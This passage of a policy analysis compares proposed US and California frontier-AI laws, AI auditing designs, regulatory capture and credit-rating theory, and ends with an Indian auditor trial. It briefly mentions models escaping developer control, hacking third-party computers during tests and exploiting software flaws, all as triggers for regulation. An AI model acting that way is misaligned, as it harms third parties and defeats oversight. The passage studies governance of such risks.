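In its July form, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The count included operations used for any later substantial modification, so a developer could not avoid the rules by splitting training into two runs. The bill sorted developers into three tiers and required audits, a public registry, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, including one a company used only internally. The Hassabis proposal, which ties review to release, would not cover such a model.

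The July text did little to establish the office that would use these strong powers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the text left most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post it created in a single line of its definitions. The official would have had 180 days to write all the required regulations. Khan's worry about capacity applies here too, since an official without staff is unlikely to notice an emergency in time to issue an order.

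The July bill also divided its potential supporters over pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. The bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praised the bill and noted that states would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the parent draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but said its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. One of the July bill's co-sponsors called it "not perfect", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

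Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the new version would leave stronger state laws in place and that the government could still block dangerous models. But the new version sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have to decide case by case which safeguards are good enough.

The SAFE AI Act would go further, requiring safety frameworks and incident reports, imposing civil penalties for violations, and giving the government emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the bill on 19 November and asked experts to comment before finishing the text. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs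 describes it as a floor that states could build on.

Transformer reports two more provisions that set the SAFE AI Act apart. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and could see a model long before its launch. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as breaking into another company's computers during a test. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even if the regulator misses a danger, though only up to the amount the company could pay. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, and companies could release several generations of models in that time.

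In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) adds that the government could order a shutdown or restrict a risky model. A shutdown order is useful only if the developer can carry it out, which it can do while the model runs on its own servers but not after it has published the weights.

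Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a broader bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of their talks in September. The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the tests.

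### Blocking a model through a court

Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to get a federal court order before it could hold back an advanced model or withdraw it from use. Politico learned of the terms from three people familiar with the effort, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) summarises them. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their advanced models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the department, which could then seek the order.

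The draft sets a high threshold for using the emergency power. The model would have to pose a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Any emergency power needs some threshold, and this one concerns expected harm, so the government could act before anyone died. Critics nonetheless accused Anthropic of letting AI companies decide how many casualties are acceptable.

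The word "imminent" may cause more trouble than the number 50, because a test can show that a model is able to attack a power grid but not that anyone is about to use it that way. Before launch, a developer could reply that no outsider has access to the model and that its safeguards will stop misuse. A judge without technical training would then have to weigh the company's experts against the government's.

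Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, which is still an issuer-pays arrangement. The draft would also stop other federal agencies from suspending a model under the same framework, and would override some state rules on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation. If the Commerce Department were slow or reluctant to act, few other officials could step in.

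Anthropic had asked for stronger government powers in June. Its Advanced AI Framework proposed testing models much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and Khan notes that the government could have blocked or reversed the release of a model that failed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by the company's head, Dario Amodei, again calls for stronger powers. It outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The outline is not a bill, and Amodei opposes a general pause.

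### Approval before release

An approval rule keeps a model off the market until an official acts, whereas an emergency power leaves it on sale until then. Under an approval rule, an understaffed agency would therefore delay safe models instead of letting dangerous ones through. The delays would hurt developers and their customers.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would bar developers from selling an advanced system across state or national borders until it met certain safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would run the tests, and outside evaluators could take part. The tests would include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its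 weaknesses, and would also examine a model's training data and weights.

According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025), the department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and a developer that broke the rules would face fines of at least $1 million a day. That minimum is small for the largest companies. A Tech Times UK headline put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $65 billion, or about $178 million a day, so the minimum fine would be around 0.6 percent of its daily revenue. A court or agency would have to impose a much larger fine to deter such a company.

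The programme was partly meant to gather evidence for a later law. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) states that the tests should give Congress the data it needs to oversee AI. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* adds that the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The plan could include licensing, a new agency or nationalisation. On 29 September 2025 the Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee.

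Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 as part of a larger package, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that the act would require companies to get approval from a regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model. In September, Schiff had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas, and that the law should require every company to have them.

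Two proposals from 2024 preceded these bills, and Congress enacted neither. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a model law with permits, monitoring of AI hardware, new liability rules and emergency powers, all under a dedicated federal agency. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* reviews the model law.

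### Limits on training and internal use

A rule about release does not cover theft or harm inside the company before launch, so some proposals reach back to development.

Sanders's Ban Superintelligence Act is the most restrictive of the bills. It would immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI, ban systems that humans cannot fully control, and regulate through permits. Unlike release rules, training permits require a decision before there is a model to test, so officials would have to rely on the size of the planned training run, the abilities of earlier models and the developer's record.

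California legislators introduced two bills on 7 December 2026 that would intervene during development without banning it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would make large developers assess and address severe threats before using a model internally and before releasing it. The state would assign independent evaluators to these developers. Its Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The bill would also protect whistleblowers. It would extend the state's existing AI rules to more companies, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

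The state would assign the evaluators, so a company could not pick a lenient one. The reported terms of Anthropic's draft bill include no comparable protection, and under the Joint Commitment each company hires its own auditor. The ASSURE Act depends more heavily on the emergency office, which would need staff who can judge a technical finding about a model quickly enough to act on it.

The other bill, Josh Becker's SB 27, would regulate computing power directly. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divided it among research, reducing risk and serving customers, and an independent party would check the figures. The emergency office could cap the computing power a company uses for frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay or limit internal use of models that automate AI research. Officials can measure computing power more easily than a model's intentions,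 but a company could meet the minimum share with poor safety research.

Federal law could still block both bills. The Great American AI Act would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate model development. Newsweek reports that the act is still a discussion draft that hasn't been formally introduced, and that its terms could conflict with California's proposals. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state law before a federal agency has standards and tests, companies could face neither state nor federal requirements for some years.

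### A government hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that the government rate AI models on a hazard scale that follows the levels used in nuclear and biological safety. This proposal is closer to a rating body than any of the industry plans are.

Biosafety levels show how such a scale can work. American laboratories use four levels, which set precautions according to the danger of the microbe. At level 1, staff handle microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and they can work on an open bench. At level 4, they handle agents such as the Ebola virus and wear sealed suits or use sealed cabinets. The international scale for nuclear events instead rates accidents and lesser incidents from 1 to 7 after they happen.

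If an AI scale followed the biosafety pattern, a high level would mean that a model needed strict safeguards, not that its developer had been careless, so customers could not read it like a car's crash-test stars. Under such a scale, a company would know in advance what it had to do when a model reached the next level. This would help with enforcement because officials would not have to argue about safeguards from scratch each time.

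The comparison with viruses is weaker for assigning a level. A virus keeps roughly the same properties from one laboratory to another, but a model's measured abilities vary with how testers elicit them and what new tools the model can use. The government would therefore have to rate models again regularly, and a company that disliked its level would have grounds to dispute the test.

### Government examiners and private verifiers

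Several of these proposals depend on outside evaluators, who are scarce. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), addresses this by starting with official examiners, who may later hand some of their work to private ones. It covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI concedes that computing power is an imperfect guide, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it, and would have the regulator adjust the threshold.

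ARI separates two judgements. Compliance means that a company follows its own published safety framework. Adequacy means that the framework meets federal minimum standards. A company could comply perfectly with a weak framework, so officials would always judge adequacy themselves. They could share the compliance work in three phases:

1. Government examiners do all of it.
2. For each area of risk, government examiners and one accredited private verifier both examine the company, which chooses the verifier.
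3. Two private verifiers examine the company. It chooses one, and the government assigns the other.

Work would move to the next phase only in areas where an official had certified that enough private capacity existed. The government would still do some of the examinations in every area, so that its staff could check the verifiers' results and maintain their own skills. If no good private market developed, the plan would stay in its first phase.

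Companies would pay the verifiers through a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also rotate verifiers, restrict movement of staff between them and the companies, and cap the share of revenue that a verifier could earn from one developer. The cap would have limited effect in a small market. With five developers, a verifier that earned the same amount from each would still get a fifth of its income from each one. The assigned verifier in the third phase is probably a better safeguard, because a lenient report would be compared with one from a verifier the company hadn't chosen, and a marked difference between the two would trigger a review.

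Khan questions whether private verifiers are needed. Governments use them elsewhere when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but she counts only about five frontier developers. Government examiners might be quicker to set up and more independent, and they could work more easily with classified information. ARI accepts much of this for the early years but expects the number of assessments to grow as companies release more models and use more of them internally.

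*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, takes the opposite view, arguing for licensing private verifiers because adequate tests don't yet exist and a paying market would draw money and talent into inventing them. Today the best independent testers, such as METR and Apollo Research, depend on whatever access they can negotiate. This is a good reason to fund testers and guarantee them access, but a weaker reason to rely on their verdicts now, since the article acknowledges that nobody can say when a model has been tested enough to count as safe. ARI's sequence, which starts with officials and adds verifiers later, fits that uncertainty better.

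### One dangerous model under four sets of rules

Suppose a company plans to launch a model in two weeks, and a late test shows that the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. The table compares what would happen under the Joint Commitment and three of the bills.

| | Joint Commitment | Anthropic's draft bill | ASSURE Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
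|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it | The company's safety team, its auditor and a board committee | The evaluator; also the Commerce Department, if the evaluator finds an imminent risk | The company and its state-assigned evaluator | The Department of Energy, which tests the model |
| Who decides | The company | A federal judge, at the department's request | The company, unless California's emergency office steps in | The Department of Energy |
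| How fast | No deadline | Up to 72 hours for the report, then as long as the court takes | The company must address the threat before it uses or releases the model | The launch waits until the model meets the criteria |
| Who can appeal | Nobody, since no outsider makes a decision | The losing side, in the federal courts | Presumably the company, in state court | Presumably the company, in federal court |
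| Penalty | None | The court can suspend release or use | The state can suspend training, use or release | At least $1 million a day for a breach |

Under the Joint Commitment, the company's directors decide whether to launch the model. They may well postpone, since a cyberattack traced to their model would be costly, but they would have a reason to go ahead if a rival were about to launch a similar one.

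Under Anthropic's draft, the department and the court could easily have too little time to act before launch. If the evaluator finished its assessment ten days before launch and used the full 72 hours to report, they would have a week. If it finished two days before, the report would not be due until the day after launch. A judge could still suspend the model then if it ran on the company's servers, but not if the company had published the weights. Because the assessments are periodic, the discovery might also come between two of them, and the evaluator might not hear of it before launch.

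The ASSURE Act would apply earlier, since the company would have to address the danger before letting its own staff use the model. An evaluator already assigned to the company would also need less time to understand the finding. The AI Risk Evaluation Act gives the strongest protection against a hasty launch, because the model would stay off the market if officials did nothing. But this rule would also delay a harmless model whenever the department fell behind.

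In an emergency, ARI's plan would let a senior official order an immediate halt to a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, in which case it would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic's plan also leaves the final decision to a judge, but it lets the company go ahead with its launch while the judge decides.

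## What theory predicts about raters and regulators

The industry plans and the bills rest on assumptions about incentives, such as that an auditor will report bad news about a client or that an official will use an unpopular power. Economists and legal scholars have worked out when such assumptions should hold. Much of their theory comes from studying other industries, especially credit rating, and it gives reasons to distrust both private raters and government reviewers.

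### Paying for a grade

Under an issuer-pays arrangement, a credit rating agency has a reason to please the issuer whose bonds it grades. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this conflict mathematically. In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. The agency gets an imperfect signal of which it is and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer then either pays to have the rating published or refuses, in which case the agency earns nothing.

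In a model by Bolton and colleagues, a rating agency weighs the fee it can earn now against the damage to its reputation if an investment it praised later defaults. Some investors see through inflated ratings, while others take them at face value. Inflating ratings is most profitable when many investors are trusting and the risk of exposure is low, so the model predicts that ratings will be worst during booms. It also predicts that agencies will be more generous to large and repeat customers.

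The few frontier developers would be customers of this kind, and they would come back with every new model. Most people who use the models can't check a safety claim for themselves.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that a rater's reputation is its main asset. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley present a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay. They blame distorted ratings more on issuers' freedom to hide ratings and on regulators' reliance on them. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) found that the reputation defence holds only under certain conditions. As Bolton and colleagues summarise that work, an agency may build a reputation through accurate ratings and then exploit it by selling inflated ones. It also has less reason to be honest when more of its business comes from complex products.

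A specialist AI rater would earn all its income from complex products and would have little reputation to lose at first. Bonds default often enough for investors to compare ratings with results, but a model that could help someone make a pathogen may never be used for that, so customers might not discover a careless rater's mistakes for years.

### Shopping for a lenient rater

Even if every rater is honest, a company may be able to get a dangerous model passed by seeking several ratings and publishing only a favorable one. Suppose that each of n raters independently passes a dangerous model with probability q. The chance that at least one of them passes it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.1, that chance rises from 10 percent with one rater to about 41 percent with five.

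The calculation assumes the raters make independent mistakes. If all five used the same flawed benchmark, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance would stay closer to 10 percent. The calculation also assumes failures remain secret. If the company had to publish every result, customers would usually see the failures beside the pass.

A stricter rule would require all five raters to pass the model. A dangerous model would then get through only once in 100,000 attempts. But if each rater also wrongly failed safe models 10 percent of the time, about 41 percent of safe models would fail at least one test. The same arithmetic applies when a company resubmits an unchanged model to one rater until it passes a noisy test.

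Bolton and colleagues found that two competing agencies can serve the market worse than one, even though two ratings contain more information, because competition makes shopping possible. This is an argument for a single body, such as FINRA, over a market of auditors. They recommend three remedies for a market with several raters:

- the issuer pays in advance, whatever the result;
- the agency discloses every rating that an issuer has asked for;
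- a regulator oversees the agencies' methods, because an agency with its fee already in hand has less reason to invest in accuracy.

Anthropic's draft bill includes something like the first remedy, but it would not stop a company from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies now support their safety claims with their own tests or tests by vendors they choose, and proposes an independent clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding.

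Auditors can have a financial tie to a company through shares as well as fees. An auditor with shares could lose more from a damaging report than from losing the client. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and have everyone else on the audit disclose theirs.

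### Capture of a government regulator

A government reviewer doesn't need fees from the companies it reviews, but it may still come to serve them. The economist George Stigler made the classic case for this in a 1971 article, "The Theory of Economic Regulation", arguing that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now identify the article with the idea.

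The argument depends on producers being able to organise more easily than consumers. As ProMarket (2021) explains, producers are few and well informed, and each has a lot at stake, so they can agree to lobby, pay for campaigns and offer jobs to former officials. Consumers are numerous and scattered, and each loses too little to make a fight worthwhile. AI development fits this description of producers well, with a few rich companies whose revenue would depend on the regulator's decisions.

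Stigler's critics accept the mechanism but not the sweeping conclusion. A later essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five core weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, in which safety rules can help the public and protect large firms at the same time. Drug companies, for example, must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and established companies can bear the cost far more easily than small ones. AI licensing could likewise keep dangerous models off the market while leaving that market to today's leading companies.

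Other organised groups would also compete with developers for influence over the regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) expects lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies to lobby a central AI regulator because AI threatens their income. They might, for instance, seek a rule requiring a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with professional work. Ball thinks all these groups could use a single regulator to slow AI down. Their opposition would weaken the developers' influence over the regulator, but would not necessarily make it better at finding biological or cyber risks.

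Capture theory gives no reason to prefer a body that the industry founds, funds and governs, because the industry controls such a body from the start, which is the outcome Stigler feared for public regulators. The theory does support giving outsiders real control over the board and keeping the regulator's powers narrow enough that they are less worth capturing.

### Political control of a government reviewer

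A public reviewer may also yield to pressure from the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the president can fire the commissioners of independent agencies. The law professor Stavros Gadinis concludes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that any federal AI regulator would answer to the White House, even if its founding law made it independent. A president could then press the regulator to pass a favoured company's model or hold back a critic's.

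PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives an early example. It reported in November that officials at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. The article does not show that anyone changed a test result, but an informal reporting line would make it harder for outsiders to tell if someone did.

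Gadinis would instead copy the way accountants write their standards. In 1973 their professional bodies set up an international standards committee, which he describes as a club for its first 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board separated from the industry that paid for it. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. From 2009 a group of securities regulators could veto appointments to the board, but had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

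For AI, a similar board would write requirements for frontier developers, and outside auditors would check that each company had met them. Gadinis thinks the companies already have much of the internal structure, such as safety frameworks and release committees, but lack an independent party to confirm that they followed their own procedures.

The history Gadinis recounts also raises an objection to his plan. The accountants' club reformed because the SEC pressured it, and the president can now fire SEC commissioners too. Accounting standards also bind companies because governments require them, so an AI board without such a law would have only voluntary members. His plan does limit political influence, since regulators who can veto an appointment can't rewrite a standard or change the verdict on one AI model, but government would still be involved.

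The columnist Gautam Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same ruling and thinks AI needs a non-partisan government agency that relies on expertise. He treats the ruling and the loss of experienced federal staff as a warning to an industry that had wanted weaker government. Such an agency is hard to create after *Slaughter*, though perhaps not impossible. Techdirt's *independent agencies* points out that on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court protected Federal Reserve governors from dismissal. Congress would have to persuade the courts that an AI regulator deserved the same exception.

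One defence of political control is that voters can remove a president who lets a dangerous model through, but not the members of a private standards board. This defence is weaker when the testing is classified or informal, because voters can't judge decisions they never hear about.

### When a company complies

Even an independent verdict is useful only if it changes what the company does. In the simplest economic account, a company obeys a rule when p × F > C, where p is the chance of being caught, F is the loss if caught, and C is the cost of complying.

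The table applies this to an imaginary developer with annual turnover of $30 billion. Obeying a testing rule would cost it $150 million, mostly in delayed sales, and it has a 20 percent chance of being caught if it breaks the rule. All the figures are illustrative except the rate of the fine, which is the maximum for AI model providers under EU law.

| | Reputation is the only penalty | Fine of 3 percent of turnover |
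|---|---|---|
| Loss if caught | $500 million in lost business | $900 million |
| Expected loss from cheating | $100 million | $180 million |
| Cost of complying | $150 million | $150 million |
| Cheaper choice | Cheat | Comply |
| Chance of being caught at which complying becomes cheaper | 30 percent | About 17 percent |

In practice a fined company would also lose some business. If the fine and the lost business added up to $1.4 billion, an 11 percent chance of being caught would be enough.

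A fine set as a share of turnover grows with the company, but the cost of complying may grow too. Suppose complying delays a launch by a month, which costs the developer 1 percent of its annual turnover. A fine of 3 percent then deters a violation only if the chance of being caught is more than one in three, whatever the company's size. Better detection, through whistleblower protection or guaranteed access, can therefore matter as much as a bigger fine.

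The condition assumes that directors correctly estimate the chance of being caught and care only about expected profit. Some would comply out of conviction, and others would risk the penalty if they thought the first company to reach some ability would win the market. The condition also assumes the company could pay. Increasing a penalty that would already bankrupt the company adds no deterrence, and the harm from a pandemic could far exceed any developer's assets.

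Ball is more optimistic about reputation. He expects frontier developers to depend on their reputation when they sell to large businesses, especially in regulated industries, and thinks an official certificate could be worth far more to them than avoiding a typical fine. His view seems most plausible for failures that hurt the customer, such as an agent that leaks a bank's records. Most victims of a pathogen attack would not be the developer's customers, and a business might keep buying a useful model even if it knew strangers could misuse it.

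### Shared reputation and free riders

AI companies have a motive to police each other because they share a reputation. After a disaster, the public and legislators may not distinguish carefully between them.

Suppose that a serious accident would cost each of six companies $1 billion, and that a joint inspection scheme would cost each of them $100 million. Suppose also that the scheme would cut the chance of an accident by 20 percentage points if all six took part. Each company would then avoid an average of $200 million in accident losses, twice what it paid for the scheme.

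Now suppose that each company's share of the scheme provides a sixth of the protection. A company that dropped out, which economists would call a free rider, would save $100 million and raise the chance of an accident by about 3.3 points, which would cost it only $33 million. The other five would bear the remaining $167 million of harm. Every company would gain from leaving, although all six would be worse off if the scheme collapsed.

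*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing models in use, argues that when nobody can compel the free riders, a voluntary agreement turns what willing companies already do into a minimum standard that binds only the signatories. It also finds that companies can't serve as the independent authority over their own claims, but limits this finding to schemes without independent certification. A consortium with accredited laboratories and independent auditors might do better, so the finding does not rule out SAFA.

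A group can reduce free riding by reserving some benefit for members. If insurers covered only certified developers, for instance, a company that left would lose its insurance as well as a little safety. Compulsory membership, as in FINRA, reduces free riding further. Even then, a small group of companies could protect their shared reputation by hiding one another's failures instead of preventing them. Their motive to police each other improves safety only if outsiders are likely to discover those failures.

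### The information gap and the queue

A developer knows what data it used, which internal tests worried its staff and which prompts bring out a model's full ability. A reviewer has to discover much of this in a few weeks. The company can exploit this gap in knowledge by withholding an awkward result, or by not running a test that might produce one. Ball adds that officials who know less than the company find it hard not to defer to its experts, so the gap can also lead to regulatory capture.

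Ball thinks that specialised private bodies would have less trouble than government keeping up with AI companies. He expects government to be slow to adopt new technology, and Congress to underfund even popular work. The office that enforces US export controls on AI chips, for example, has wide bipartisan support but too little money and outdated computer systems. Companies might also tell a neutral private body things they would hide from a regulator that could use the information to prosecute them. He concedes, though, that the American and British AI safety institutes have mostly hired capable staff.

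A reviewer can have access to every company's models, an advantage no developer has. It can notice when one company's model scores oddly low on a test that similar models pass, and ask why. A public office or a single industry body could do this if it had guaranteed access, but an auditor with only one AI client could not.

Even expert reviewers can fall behind if companies release models quickly. By Little's law, the average number of reviews under way equals the number of releases per week multiplied by the number of weeks each review takes. According to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, or about 0.57 a week. If each review took 30 days, or about 4.3 weeks, reviewing every release at that pace would mean about 2.4 reviews under way at once for Google alone. Five companies releasing at the same pace would need about 12. If each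 review occupied ten specialists, again an illustrative figure, the office would need more than 120 people working on reviews at any time.

These averages assume that the reviewer keeps up. If the office could handle only two Google reviews at once, it would finish about 0.47 a week and fall behind by roughly one model every ten weeks. Depending on the law, models would then launch unexamined or face growing delays. Competing companies also tend to release models close together, so an office staffed for the average would still fall behind in busy months.

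A reviewer could shorten the queue by examining only major releases, or by sharing results between similar models. Both options require a way to tell which changes are minor. Ball notes that developers already adjust some models almost weekly. If every weekly change to one model needed its own 30-day review, more than four reviews of that model would always be in progress. He would therefore regulate the company, including its research practices and internal models, rather than each model separately.

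### Licensing the private regulators

Two proposals try to combine private expertise with public authority. Both would have a government license private regulators, which would then oversee the developers.

| | Regulatory markets | Private governance |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
| Must developers take part? | Yes, by buying the services of a licensed regulator | No, they opt in |
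| Who sets the goals | The government | Mainly the private bodies, under a public commission |
| What a developer gains | It meets a legal duty | Protection from lawsuits over users' misuse |
| What happens to a lax regulator | It can lose its licence | It can lose its licence, and all its clients lose their protection |

Hadfield and Clark argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), developed from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), that governments lack the technical means to turn a goal into workable tests, while industry standards leave value judgements to people the public did not choose. They propose that the government decide what result it wants and private regulators compete to find the best way of achieving it. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would cover.

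They work through the example of biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would then assess licence applicants against a general principle: each must give high confidence that a model it has cleared cannot be manipulated into helping people outside governments make listed toxins. The group would keep re-examining licence holders and tighten its criteria as knowledge improved. Developers could switch between licensed companies based on cost and efficiency, but any company that fell below the required safety standard could lose its licence.

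That last condition is meant to prevent rating shopping, but it works only if the government can measure the result. Officials can judge a regulator of self-driving cars by counting crashes, but counting bioweapon attacks wouldn't work for AI models, because even a careless regulator could go years without an attack. Officials would have to repeat some of the red-teaming themselves, which requires the expertise that the scheme was supposed to supply.

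Hadfield and Clark acknowledge other weaknesses. Private regulators might help their customers cheat, and governments might not pay for proper supervision. They cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes as warnings. They also accept that an industry with two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market of regulators. They favor private regulators partly because a government could supervise five or ten of them more easily than a thousand companies. That advantage would apply to AI in hiring or banking, but not to frontier development, where Khan counted only about five companies.

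A new regulator might not stay independent either. *Both eyes open* (2023) models such a market formally and examines whether start-ups in it would survive or AI companies would buy them.

Under Ball's proposal, a public commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards, to certify developers and audit them every year. The proposal relies on rewarding certified developers with protection from lawsuits under tort law, the law of compensation for harm, when users misuse their models. Ball compares this with the telephone network, since a fraud victim can't sue the phone company. The protection would not cover developers who were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or a loss of control in which a model escaped from the company's own systems and caused harm.

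To stop companies from choosing the most lenient body, Ball would make all of a body's clients share the penalty for its failures. If a body ignored one developer's failures, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. Each client would therefore have a direct financial reason to avoid a lax body and to watch its other clients, which is a stronger motive than a shared reputation.

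Revoking a rating body's licence may be too severe a penalty to use. If one body certified four of the five leading developers, revocation would expose all four to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong. A commission might well hesitate, and the companies would know it. Ball himself calls revocation a "blunt instrument" for serious misconduct only.

Another problem is that the reward would shield certified developers from lawsuits over cyberattacks and biological attacks by users, so they would face less pressure from the courts over two of the three main risks. Ball suggests adjustments, such as limiting full protection to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage, but weaker protection would attract fewer developers. Since joining is voluntary, a developer would opt in only if it expected certification to cost less than the combined value of the lawsuits avoided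 and any gain in reputation.

### The size of each effect

Theory does not show which of these designs is safer, because that depends on how often each reviewer would pass a dangerous model. If a government reviewer and five private raters would each pass one 10 percent of the time, a company that can shop among the private raters would get a pass from at least one of them 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent from the government. But if political pressure raised the government's rate to 30 percent and better methods lowered each private rater's to 5 percent, shopping would succeed about 23 percent of the time, and the private raters would be the safer choice.

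Stigler's theory and the credit-rating models don't establish which of these cases is closer to the truth for AI. That depends on how often raters make the same mistakes, how much business a bad grade costs and how far officials give in to pressure. Researchers have measured some of these quantities in other industries, most directly the effect of who pays the rater.

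## Experiments and statistical studies of private raters

### A randomised trial of auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases.

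The system already had several of the safeguards that planners now propose for AI auditors. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar a firm that filed false reports. Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audit reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

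Duflo and her co-authors worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to file this type of audit. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new arrangement with four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees;
- independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning;
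- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

The engineers also measured pollution at some of the plants that kept the old system. For soot and dust, auditors under the old system reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new arrangement cut that figure to roughly 5 percent.

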